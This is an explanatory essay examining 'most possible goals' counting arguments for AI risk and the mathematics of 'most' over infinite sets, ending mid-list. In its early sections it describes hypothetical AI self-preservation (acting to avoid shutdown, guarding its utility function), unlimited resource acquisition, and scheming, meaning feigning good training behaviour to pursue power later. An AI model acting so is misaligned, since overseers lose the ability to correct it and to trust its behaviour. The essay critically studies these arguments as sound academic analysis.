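# Arguments from "most possible goals" in the case for AI risk

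## What does an argument from "most possible goals" claim?

Several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous start from the premise that most goals an AI could have share some troubling feature. The conclusion is that an AI people actually build will probably have a goal with that feature too. This is called a counting argument, in which a feature is judged likely because most of the possibilities have it.

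The pattern appears in claims about how alien machine minds would be, whether AI systems would seek power, how much harm a small error in a goal could do, and whether an AI might feign good behaviour during training. People often conflate these claims, which cover different subjects but share a structure. Each relies heavily on one assumption that authors tend to leave out.

### Goals, rewards and training

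In this literature, a goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Philosophers often call this a "final goal" to distinguish it from an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues only because it helps with something else. If a collector wants a rare stamp for its own sake and takes an evening job to pay for it, the stamp is a final goal and the job is an instrumental one.

Theorists usually represent an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how strongly the agent prefers it. A chess program might have a utility of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,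 adopts this model. He grants that it is a substantive assumption about how agents choose, but notes that it puts no limit on what they choose for, since any ranking of outcomes fits it. That makes the model convenient for talking about all possible goals at once. With three outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, every possible goal is a point in a cube, and one can ask how much of the cube has a given feature. (The cube holds infinitely many points, so "how much" needs a definition.)

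A reward function also assigns numbers, this time to states that a system can reach, and its main use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of building AI systems, the system attempts a task, the reward function scores the attempt, and small automatic adjustments make high scores more likely next time. The designers don't enter a goal directly. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes two ways the outcome can differ from what the designers intended. First, they may reward the wrong thing. One group wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles that kept collecting points. Second, the system may learn something unintended even if the reward is fine. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked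 up shields because they helped against the monsters, but it kept picking up shields in places with no monsters.

During training, the goals "avoid attacks" and "own shields" would have led to much the same behaviour, so rewarding that behaviour could not favour one goal over the other. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the worry to future systems that outperform people at many critical tasks. Such systems could learn internal goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them in situations that training did not cover. The question of what most goals are like matters mainly because developers cannot simply write the goal in.

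### Two theses about goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named two claims that most later discussion takes for granted. One is the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, and he sees no contradiction in a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to instil.

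His other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some means serve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so its utility function gives being off a very low score, and it will act to stay on even without a fear of death or a survival instinct. It will also tend to protect its utility function, since a future version with a different one would work towards something else. And it will try to acquire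 space, time, matter and energy, because more of these helps with "almost all goals". Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might gain by openly giving itself a taste for revenge if that deters others from attacking it.

Bostrom's similar list consists of survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people do things like file tax returns without feeling one. In his formal statement, which is more guarded than Omohundro's, he claims that each item raises the chance of success for a *wide range* of final goals in a wide range of situations, so *many* intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. However, he introduces this statement with a sentence about almost any intelligent agent and almost any final goal.

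The two wordings are not equivalent. For example, people in a wide range of occupations keep bees, but most people do not. In the comments under *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader defends the stronger wording, that the "vast majority" of possible goals for a superintelligent AI would lead to doom. The reader argues that people had tried to describe harmless goals, such as putting one strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, and that the descriptions proved flawed when examined. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources forever to recount them, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cares about. These examples show that modest-sounding goals can have far-reaching consequences. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence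 about all possible goals, and Bostrom himself says the incentive to acquire unlimited resources may be weaker for agents that lack easy ways of getting them or that face rivals of similar power.

### The shared form

Written out in full, an argument from most possible goals has four steps.

1. There is a space of possible goals (or of possible minds).
2. Most of that space has feature X.
3. The process that produces real AI systems picks goals roughly as the chosen weighting over that space would.
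4. So a real AI will probably have feature X.

Step 3 is the sampling premise. Step 2 describes a space of possibilities but not how engineers arrive at one of them, so without step 3 nothing follows about any machine that anyone will build. Authors often argue at length for step 2 and then move straight to the conclusion.

Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, observe that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which "may or may not be typical of goals in general". Human intentions, technical limits and training materials will all constrain those goals. They write that any strong reasons to think AI goals will still be close to arbitrary should be stated more clearly than they have been. They make the same complaint about the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who reached sceptical results about instrumental convergence but also assumed that an AI's desires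 are a random draw from all possible desires.

### Four arguments of this form

*Most minds are unlike ours.* Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, are close together in that space. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, depicts human minds as a single tiny dot. Feature X here is having motives foreign to humans, and the conclusion is that an AI will probably have such motives. The Arbital entry itself concludes, more cautiously, that we should distrust any claim about *all* AIs because the space is so varied.

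*Most goals make power useful.* Power here means the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and a goal has feature X if an agent with that goal does better by gaining more power. Tarsney puts the idea in terms of probability, saying that an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue power. Several researchers have proved related theorems that hold under certain conditions.

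*Most near-misses of human values are disastrous.* This argument is only about goals close to what people want. It claims that most of them would produce an outcome with little or no value if a very capable system pursued them to the limit. Bales and colleagues illustrate the worry with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. They suggest that a sufficiently capable AI whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours might resemble the spirits that grant such wishes.

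*Most goals that fit training belong to schemers.* A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. Suppose one AI's final goal is to make paperclips and another's is to calculate digits of pi, and both have worked out that their developers will alter them if they score badly in training. Each has a reason to score well now and pursue its goal later. A huge variety of goals could give an AI this reason, while comparatively few would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended. So most goals compatible with good training scores seem to be schemers' goals. This argument drew sharp criticism in 2024.

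None of these four features entails another. A mind can be utterly unlike ours and still be harmless, for example if its only final goal is never to act. The goal of curing malaria makes power useful but is benign. The near-miss argument concerns goals that resemble human values, so it would apply even if developers had avoided the alien motives of the first argument. Scheming depends on why a system behaves well, so two systems with identical training records may differ in whether they are scheming. The arguments also count possibilities in different spaces (all minds, all utility functions, goals close to human values, and goals that survive training), so a count in one space does not transfer to another.

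Authors nevertheless combine the arguments, sometimes for good reason. Bostrom's conclusion links two of them. An AI might well have calculating pi as its only final goal, and that goal would give it reasons to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, including humans. Calculating pi is harmless in itself, and the danger comes from combining a goal that gives people no weight with means that affect them. In counting terms, a randomly chosen goal is likely both to be bad and to give an AI reason to seek power. If 95 per cent of goals are bad and 95 per cent give an AI reason to seek power, then at least 90 per cent do both, provided that both figures come from the same space of goals under the same weighting. But both arguments assume the same random choice of goal, and anyone who rejects that assumption for one has usually rejected it for the other.

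Bostrom writes that a pi-calculating AI would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values. This is a claim about engineering, which could be true or false whatever the proportions of different goals in the space of possible goals. It supplies part of the argument that a count of goals alone would leave out.

### An urn and a key

If someone thoroughly shakes an urn containing 990 red balls and 10 white ones, then draws a ball without looking, the probability that it is red is 99 per cent. All four steps of the argument hold here. The balls are the space, being red is feature X, and the shaking and blind draw make the sampling premise true.

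Now suppose a front door's key has five notches, each cut to one of six depths. That allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 different keys, and exactly one of them opens the door. If the locksmith who fitted the lock cuts a key for it, we should expect her key to work, even though more than 99.9 per cent of possible keys would fail. The reasoning used for the urn would imply that her key will almost certainly fail, and the proportion here is far more lopsided than the urn's. That reasoning doesn't apply to her key because she chose it to fit the lock.

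The sampling premise can be somewhat false without ruining the argument. Suppose the white balls are larger, so that each is twice as likely to be drawn as any one red ball. The chance of drawing white rises from 1 per cent to just under 2, so red is still far more likely. In general, if the real process makes no possibility more than *k* times as likely as the chosen weighting does, then the probability of getting a possibility without feature X is at most *k* times the share of the space that lacks it. If an enormous majority of the space has X, then X remains likely even when the sampling is fairly biased. The argument does fail for the locksmith, who makes one key 7,776 times as likely as a blind draw would.

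AI developers fall somewhere between the two cases. Unlike someone drawing from an urn, they select hard for good performance, but they have no equivalent of the lock's specification to work from. The system that hoarded shields illustrates this. Training found a policy that coped with monsters, which a random policy is unlikely to do, but the policy also hoarded shields, which nobody intended. Counting possible goals can't show how far training departs from a random draw, or in which direction, because that depends on how training works.

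On a more modest reading of the sampling premise, the randomness stands for a forecaster's ignorance of what an agent wants. Tarsney speaks of randomly generated goals in this sense. On this reading, someone with no information about an AI's goals should favour none of them in advance, whether or not training resembles a lottery. This version is easier to accept, but it stops applying as soon as the forecaster learns something relevant about how the developers chose the system.

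The conclusion can also be more modest. Tarsney reconstructs a case for risk that combines the tendency to seek power with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of giving an AI the intended values. Together, these claims are meant to show that developers should not be *extremely* confident, before releasing a very capable AI, that it lacks the tendency. This conclusion needs a much weaker sampling premise than "the AI will probably seek power" does, since it is enough that training does not reliably remove the tendency. But it depends heavily on alignment being difficult, and Tarsney says he is unsure whether it will be.

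## What can "most" mean when there are infinitely many goals?

An urn holds finitely many balls and a lock has finitely many combinations, so "most" of them means more than half. But there are infinitely many utility functions, even over only three outcomes, so the claim that most of them have some feature needs a definition of "most". Mathematicians have several definitions, and the same set of goals can count as "most" under one but not under another.

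To compare them, suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to outcome *a*, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between outcomes *b* and *c*. Ignoring ties, the agent goes left if it ranks *a* highest and right otherwise. Do most goals favour the right door?

### Cardinality

Two infinite sets have the same cardinality if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. By this standard, just as many goals favour the left door as the right, even though the right door leads to two outcomes and the left to only one.

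This is easiest to see if only one number varies. Suppose the better outcome behind the right door has a utility of 0.9, and call the utility of *a* *x*. The agent goes right if *x* is below 0.9 and left if it is above. The first range is nine times as long as the second. But the formula 1 − *x*/9 pairs every value below 0.9 with exactly one value above it. For instance, it pairs 0 with 1, and 0.45 with 0.95. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel notes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that such a pairing exists between any two line segments, whatever their lengths. A one-to-one pairing is therefore no reason to give two sets equal probability.

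Cardinality defines a majority when one infinite set is larger than the other. An infinite list could contain every goal that has a finite description, but no list could contain every utility function on three outcomes. In this sense, most goals have no finite description. This doesn't help with forecasting, because any goal stored in a computer's finite memory has a finite description and so belongs to the minority.

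### Frequency in a list

Suppose we list only the goals with finite descriptions. We can calculate what share of the first 10 favour the right door, then the first 100, the first 1,000 and so on. If the share approaches some value, that value is the limiting frequency.

But the value depends on the order of the list. If left-favouring and right-favouring goals alternate, the limiting frequency of right-favouring goals is one half. Rearranging the same goals so that two right-favouring goals follow each left-favouring one raises it to two-thirds. Every goal still appears exactly once, because there are infinitely many of each kind.

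Some orders give no value at all. For example, a list could start with one left-favouring goal, then two right-favouring, four left-favouring and eight right-favouring, with each block twice as long as the one before. The right door's share is two-thirds at the end of each right-favouring block and falls back towards one-third by the end of the next block, so it never settles. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) studies sequences like this, which are a problem for strict frequentism, the view that a probability is a limiting frequency. The paper replaces the missing number with a form of imprecise probability, built from the values that the frequency keeps returning to. In this list, those values fill the range from one-third to two-thirds.

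Coin tosses come in an order that nobody chose. Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory of probability, wanted to exclude sequences such as strictly alternating tails and heads, in which heads has a limiting frequency of one half but anyone can predict the next toss. As an article from EBSCO explains, he required the frequency to stay the same in any subsequence picked out by position alone, such as every second toss. But this requirement still presupposes a series of trials in a given order, and possible goals have no order until someone lists them.

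Giving every goal on the list the same probability doesn't work either. As Shackel points out, equal probabilities over a countable infinity (one that can be listed) can't add up to 1. The total is infinite if each goal's probability is positive, and zero if each is zero. So any probability distribution over infinitely many listable goals has to favour some of them, unless we deny that probabilities add up across infinitely many possibilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti did deny this, but Shackel thinks the resulting theory may be too weak.

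### Measure

A measure gives sets a size, as length, area and volume do. In the cube of utility functions for three outcomes, the region where *a* has the highest utility takes up one-third of the volume, because the regions for *b* and *c* have the same shape. Goals that favour the right door, those that rank *b* or *c* highest, fill the other two-thirds. Drawing the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 likewise makes *b* or *c* the best outcome with probability two-thirds.

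In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) draw reward functions from the same uniform distribution. They note that it is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one spread as evenly as possible over the range. They also consider distributions that put all their weight on a single reward function. The action that function favours is then certain to be optimal, and choosing a different function can reverse the result.

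The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that length, area, volume and even mass satisfy the standard axioms of probability once they are scaled to total 1, though nobody thinks that mass is a kind of probability. Therefore, the geometric fact that right-favouring goals fill two-thirds of a cube can serve as a forecast only if the sampling premise holds for this weighting.

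The figure of two-thirds also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose *a* is a warehouse full of staples, *b* is a warehouse full of paperclips in red boxes, and *c* is the same paperclips in blue boxes. An agent that doesn't care about colour values *b* and *c* equally. Its choice of door then depends on two independent numbers, one for staples and one for paperclips, so it chooses the right door half the time. If colour is irrelevant to nine goals in ten and the rest value all three outcomes independently, the right door is best for 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 of goals, or just under 52 per cent.

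We can also shift the answer the other way. Suppose the staples could come in boxes of nine colours, and we list these as nine outcomes behind the left door. With independent utilities for all eleven outcomes, the left door now wins nine times in eleven, or about 82 per cent of the time, even though the staples and paperclips are the same as before.

Independent utilities give a lot of weight to agents that love paperclips in red boxes and hate them in blue ones. Such agents are possible, but how much weight they deserve depends on what kinds of agent we expect to meet, and dividing outcomes more finely can't settle that. Tarsney assumes neither independence nor uniformity, but he does require the weighting to be symmetric, meaning it stays the same when outcomes swap utilities. It must also give some probability to every region of the cube with any volume, and none to the goals that value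 all outcomes equally. Duplicate outcomes break the symmetry, because *b* and *c* always have the same utility while *a* and *b* usually don't.

### Bertrand's chord problem

In 1888, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published what is now the standard warning about choosing at random from an infinite set. He considered an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle. There are three natural ways to calculate this probability.

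- Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction at random. As John Norton, in *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*, explains, the possible directions form three angles of 60 degrees, and only chords in the middle angle are longer than the side. The answer is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction and choose at random where it crosses the diameter at right angles to it. The chord is longer than the side if it crosses within half a radius of the centre. The answer is 1/2.
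- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than the side if its midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Each calculation applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. But each one spreads the probability evenly over a different quantity (an angle, a distance or an area). Shackel attributes the problem to the fact that, when the possibilities form a continuum, the principle requires only that sets of equal measure get equal probability, so someone must supply a measure first. There is no natural measure on chords, and Shackel suspects that one could get any answer between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable measure.

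Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Louis Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that Bertrand's question is vague and that each clear version of it has its own consistent answer. Shackel replies that Bertrand was asking about random choice in general, and that not knowing how someone will pick the chord is just more ignorance, which the principle was supposed to handle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to derive a single answer from the problem's symmetries, but Shackel thinks this replaces the original question with a narrower one.

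Shackel rules out the answer of 1/4 because all diameters share the same midpoint, so the midpoint method gives infinitely many of the longest chords a combined probability of zero. In the later paper *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, Shackel (2024) maintains that the two remaining answers both have a fully rigorous formulation.

The dispute is about what ignorance alone can justify. A known physical process can remove the difficulty. In one of Shackel's examples, the chords are the paths of birds flying over a circular flower bed, and the birds' habits could well determine a definite probability. For AI, the corresponding process is training, and someone who knew how training selects goals could use that knowledge instead of assuming an even spread.

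Goals can produce a similar conflict without any geometry. Suppose an agent's best outcome has utility 1, its worst has utility 0, and the one in between has utility *m*. The agent prefers the middle outcome for certain to a fifty-fifty gamble on the other two if *m* is above 0.5. If we spread *m* evenly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers certainty under half of all goals. If we spread the square of *m* evenly instead, it does so under three-quarters of them, because *m* is above 0.5 whenever its square is above 0.25. Even if *m* seems more natural to use than its square, our ignorance of what the agent wants isn't the reason.

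### When there are infinitely many outcomes

With three outcomes, we can at least start from ordinary volume. If outcomes vary continuously, as the temperature of a room does, then a utility function is a curve, and the space of such curves has infinitely many dimensions. The mathematicians Hunt, Sauer and Yorke explain in *Prevalence* why ordinary volume has no useful counterpart there.

If a ball in this space had finite volume, so would any collection of separate balls inside it. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, infinitely many separate balls of a quarter of its radius fit inside. These smaller balls all have the same volume, because moving a shape doesn't change its size, so their total can be finite only if each has zero volume. But countably many balls of that size cover the whole space, so the whole space would also have zero volume. So unless the whole space has zero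 volume, every ball, however small, must have infinite volume.

One can still choose a particular probability distribution over curves, but one then has to defend that choice. Hunt and colleagues offer a substitute for "almost every", which they call prevalence. It classifies some sets of exceptions as negligible but doesn't measure fractions, so it can't distinguish a feature shared by a third of goals from one shared by two-thirds.

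### Genericity

Mathematicians who work with such spaces often call a property "generic". The definition, based on work by René Baire in 1899, uses closeness instead of size, so "generic" does not mean "likely". A set is open if all points sufficiently close to any member also belong to it. It is dense if it has members as close as we like to every point in the space. A property is generic if it holds at every point shared by all the sets in some countable list of open, dense sets.

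An open, dense set can have a very small total length. Suppose we list the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an open interval of length 1/200, the next with one of length 1/400, and so on, halving each time. The intervals have a total length of at most 1/100. Their union is open, and it is dense because there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. If we repeat this with totals of 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and so on, the set of points that belong to all of these unions has length zero, even though belonging to all of them is generic in the topological sense.

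The Liouville numbers are a well-known case. These are irrational numbers that fractions approximate extremely closely. For every whole number *n*, some fraction *p*/*q* with *q* greater than 1 is within 1/*q*ⁿ of the number. One example has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and 0 everywhere else. Hunt and colleagues point out that being a Liouville number is generic, even though the Liouville numbers have measure zero. For the agent with three outcomes, it is therefore a generic property of goals that *m* is a Liouville number, but the probability of this is zero if *m* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

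Conflicts like this also occur in the study of systems that change over time. Hunt and colleagues describe a family of maps that turn a circle through a chosen angle and add a small wobble. The angles that lead to a stable repeating cycle form an open, dense set however small the wobble is. But as the wobble shrinks, the probability of picking such an angle at random falls towards zero.

In the example of the two doors, neither preference is generic, because neither the left-favouring goals nor the right-favouring ones come close to every point in the cube. Genericity therefore doesn't settle which door most goals favour. It is better suited to proving that something exists. Stefan Banach, for example, proved that some continuous curves have no definite slope anywhere by showing that such curves are generic.

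### Counting within orbits

Another approach avoids measuring the whole space. Take any one utility function and write down every version of it that results from swapping its values among the outcomes. This collection is called its orbit. If the values are 1, 0.6 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to *a*, *b* and *c*:

| Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* | Door favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
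| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Left |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Right |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Right |

The right door wins in four cases out of six, and would do so with any three different values. Most goals favour the right door in the sense that it wins a majority within every such orbit. Each orbit is finite, so this is ordinary counting, and nobody has to decide how to weight one orbit against another. Turner and colleagues use this sense of "most" in their theorems about power-seeking, which therefore don't rely on uniform rewards.

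This approach counts the members of an orbit equally, but developers have no reason to do the same. Someone who wants staples will try to build an agent that ranks *a* highest, although four of the six rearrangements rank something else highest. The result also depends on how we list the outcomes, as volume does. If *b* and *c* are the same paperclips in different boxes, we could merge them into one outcome. Each orbit would then have only two members (provided the two outcomes have different values), and each door would be the better choice for one of them.

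### Weighting by simplicity

Another option is to give more weight to goals with short descriptions. A common rule gives a goal a weight of (1/2)^*L*, where *L* is the length in bits (binary digits) of its shortest description. A goal that takes 3 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. To keep the total weight from exceeding 1, the description language must not allow any complete description to be the beginning of another.

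Under this rule, a single goal can have a large share of the weight even when there are infinitely many goals. Suppose the shortest descriptions in some language are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, with one goal for each. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. If the goal described by 0 favours the left door and all the others favour the right, each door has half the total weight.

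The weights depend on the choice of language. In another language, the goal described by 0 might need 30 bits, and some right-favouring goal might be described by 0 instead. If a 20-bit prefix is enough to translate any description from one language into another, no goal's weight can fall by more than a factor of about a million. But that is more than enough to turn a near-certainty into a remote possibility.

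Weighting goals by simplicity at least resembles something that could happen in training, since a learning method may have an inductive bias towards simple solutions, meaning that it tends to reach them rather than others that fit the data equally well. Whether a method has this bias, and which solutions are simple for a given neural network, are empirical questions. A goal that takes one word to state in English might be complicated for a network to represent, or the reverse.

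The table lists the input each sense of "most" requires, and what we can and cannot conclude from that sense about how likely a goal is.

| Sense of "most" | Input needed | What it can say | What it cannot say about likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | Two sets of goals | Whether one set is a higher order of infinity | Which of two equally numerous sets is likelier |
| Limiting frequency | A list of goals in a fixed order | The share of goals with a feature along that list, if it settles | Whether real systems acquire goals in anything like that order |
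| Measure | A division into outcomes and a measure on the resulting space | The share of the space that has a feature | Whether training picks goals in line with that measure |
| Genericity | A notion of closeness between goals | Whether the exceptions are small in Baire's sense | Any probability, since a generic feature can have probability zero |
| Orbit counting | A list of outcomes whose values can be swapped | Whether a feature has a majority within every orbit | Which member of an orbit training will produce |
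| Simplicity weighting | A language for describing goals | The share of weight that each goal or feature receives | Whether training favours goals that are short in that language |

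## When do physicists accept an argument from what is typical?

Physicists have used one of these senses of "most", measure, with great success for more than a century. They explain that a gas fills its container because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are spread out. Physicists and philosophers have tried similar reasoning on the constants of nature, but those results are much more disputed.

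### Why gases spread out

Suppose a wall confines 100 gas molecules to the left half of a box, and someone removes the wall. If each molecule is later equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the probability that all 100 are on the left is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. The probability that between 40 and 60 are on the left is over 96 per cent. A few cubic centimetres of air contain about 10²⁰ molecules. With that many, the share on the left typically differs from one half by about 5 parts in 100 billion. The probability that they are all on the left, written as a decimal, starts with about 30 billion billion zeros.

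The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann based an explanation on this in the late nineteenth century. The microstate of a gas is the position and momentum of every molecule. Each microstate is a point in phase space, which has six dimensions per molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same at the scale we can observe, and its entropy is proportional to the logarithm of its volume in phase space. Removing the wall doubles the available volume once for every molecule. The macrostate in which the gas is evenly spread, called equilibrium, takes up almost all of that volume.

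In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein stresses that no single equilibrium microstate is special. Equilibrium microstates vastly outnumber the others, so the motion of the molecules would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas out of equilibrium for long.

There are exceptions. Boltzmann's critic Josef Loschmidt pointed out that reversing every molecule's velocity just after the gas has spread out would send it back to the left. Another critic, Ernst Zermelo, noted that almost any gas will eventually return there on its own. Boltzmann answered that his claim was only about most microstates. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a thousand ones in a row is possible, and decides the dice must be loaded because he has never seen it happen.

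### Why physicists measure by volume

"Most" here refers to volume in phase space, which physicists call the Liouville measure. They choose it mainly because the laws of mechanics preserve it. Take one molecule moving freely along a line, and plot its position horizontally and its momentum vertically. A small square on this plot is a set of possible starting states, with the faster ones at the top. As time passes, the top edge moves further to the right than the bottom edge, so the square leans over into a parallelogram. Its base and height stay the same, so its area does too. Liouville's theorem extends this result to any number of molecules that obey classical mechanics.

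Most other weightings change over time. Suppose we count states in the left half of the box double, so that the histories in which a molecule is on the left at noon have a total weight of 2/3. By one o'clock, those histories have mixed evenly through the box, and the same weighting applied then gives them a total of 1/2. Goldstein rules out such weightings because what counts as typical shouldn't depend on the time. He also requires a weighting natural enough that people could have agreed on it before considering the phenomenon they want to explain.

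These requirements don't always pick out a single measure. If a permanent wall divided the box, the motion would preserve both ordinary volume and a measure that counts volume in the left half double. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) therefore treats the choice of measure as still needing justification.

### Typicality and its critics

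A feature is typical if nearly all possibilities have it under a measure with an independent justification. Goldstein cares only that the exceptions have a measure far below 1, and sees no real difference between a measure of 1/2 and one of 3/4. The right-hand door in the earlier example was best for two-thirds of goals, so it is not the typical choice by this standard.

One advantage of such a strict standard is that the exact choice of measure matters less. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) notes that a whole class of measures gives the same notion of "most". This is exactly true when the exceptions have measure zero. When they are merely rare, it depends on how much the measures differ. A gas of 10²⁰ molecules will still almost certainly be spread out even if some microstates are weighted up to a million times more heavily than their volume implies. But if each molecule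 is independently twice as likely to be in the left half as in the right, the effect accumulates. With 100 molecules, the all-left arrangement becomes about 3 trillion times likelier. With 10²⁰, a typical gas has about two-thirds of its molecules on the left. A modest bias can therefore change what is typical if it applies to many components at once.

Joel Lebowitz, Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert have also defended explanations from typicality, and Isaac Wilhelm has proposed a formal theory of them. Supporters of these explanations usually distinguish typicality from probability. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) points out that we can repeat a random experiment and record how often each result occurs, but we can't repeat the whole universe. A measure over the universe's possible initial states therefore identifies what is typical without giving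 a frequency. *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) objects that typicality is just probability under another name, and asks how small the set of exceptions must be. For a gas, the exceptions are so rare that any sensible threshold would do.

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl raise the more serious problem that the size of the equilibrium region doesn't explain why a gas moves into it. In the box with the permanent wall, for example, nearly all arrangements of the molecules across both halves are evenly spread, and the motion still preserves volume. Yet a gas that starts on the left stays there.

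Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, add a condition on the motion. A system is ergodic if, in the long run, the share of time it spends in each region of its phase space equals that region's share of the volume. They argue that gases reach equilibrium if they are ergodic everywhere except in a very small region, and that there is evidence that real gases are. Goldstein considers ergodicity irrelevant, because a gas spreads out quickly but would take far longer than the age of the universe to explore its phase space. But he also has to assume that the motion is not "ridiculously special". Frigg, Werndl and Goldstein therefore all assume something about how molecules move, but disagree about how strong the assumption must be.

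### The same count applied to the past

Most of the microstates consistent with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a more melted cube an hour later, which is correct. But the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. Reversing all the velocities in a set of these microstates gives another set that looks the same and has equal volume in phase space. So most of these microstates also came from a more melted cube an hour earlier. The count therefore wrongly implies that the ice formed by itself in lukewarm water and is only now melting again.

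This is false, and the same reasoning fails whenever we infer the past from the present macrostate alone. It would imply that our photographs and history books are chance arrangements of matter rather than records of earlier events. Physicists correct it by adding the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. They then count only the microstates compatible with that beginning, and in most of these entropy has risen ever since.

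Roger Penrose estimated that the required initial states take up one part in 10 to the power of 10¹²³ of the available phase space. Boltzmann once suggested that such a state could have arisen as a chance fluctuation out of equilibrium. Richard Feynman called this "ridiculous". A fluctuation just large enough to produce the present world would be much more likely than one that also produced an even more ordered past, so if Boltzmann were right, we should expect new evidence about the past to disagree with what we already have. But when we dig in new places, we find fossils like the ones we already know. Feynman concluded that physicists must add the ordered past to their laws as a separate hypothesis.

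Goldstein hopes the initial state will turn out to be natural in another sense. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, so under gravity an even spread of matter has *low* entropy, and an even spread seems the least contrived way for a universe to start. Even if he is right, this is a claim about how the universe began, which nobody could have inferred by counting present microstates.

### Constants with no upper limit

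Fine-tuning arguments apply a similar count to the constants of nature. Life seems to require some constants to fall within narrow ranges. Many authors conclude that a universe with life is improbable and needs an explanation, such as a designer or a vast collection of other universes.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates the calculation with a constant that must lie between 8.0 and 20.2 for life to exist. If it could take any value from 0 to 1,000,000 with equal probability, the chance of a suitable value would be 12.2 in a million. If the laws of physics allow any positive value, however, the range is unbounded. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, object that a uniform weighting over such a range is not normalisable, meaning that no scaling gives it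 a total probability of 1. Equal probabilities over an infinite list of goals are impossible for the same reason, with each goal playing the role that an interval of length 1 plays here.

Another option is to calculate the probability for a range from 0 to *L* and let *L* grow. The chance of a life-permitting value is then 12.2/*L*, which approaches zero. But the chance also approaches zero for a window from almost zero to 10 billion. If the narrow window is evidence of design, so is the wide one, even though nobody would find a constant remarkable if it could vary that much without preventing life. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, add that standard methods of updating beliefs can't raise a probability of zero, so on these figures no hypothesis could make a life-permitting universe more likely.

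Defenders have several replies:

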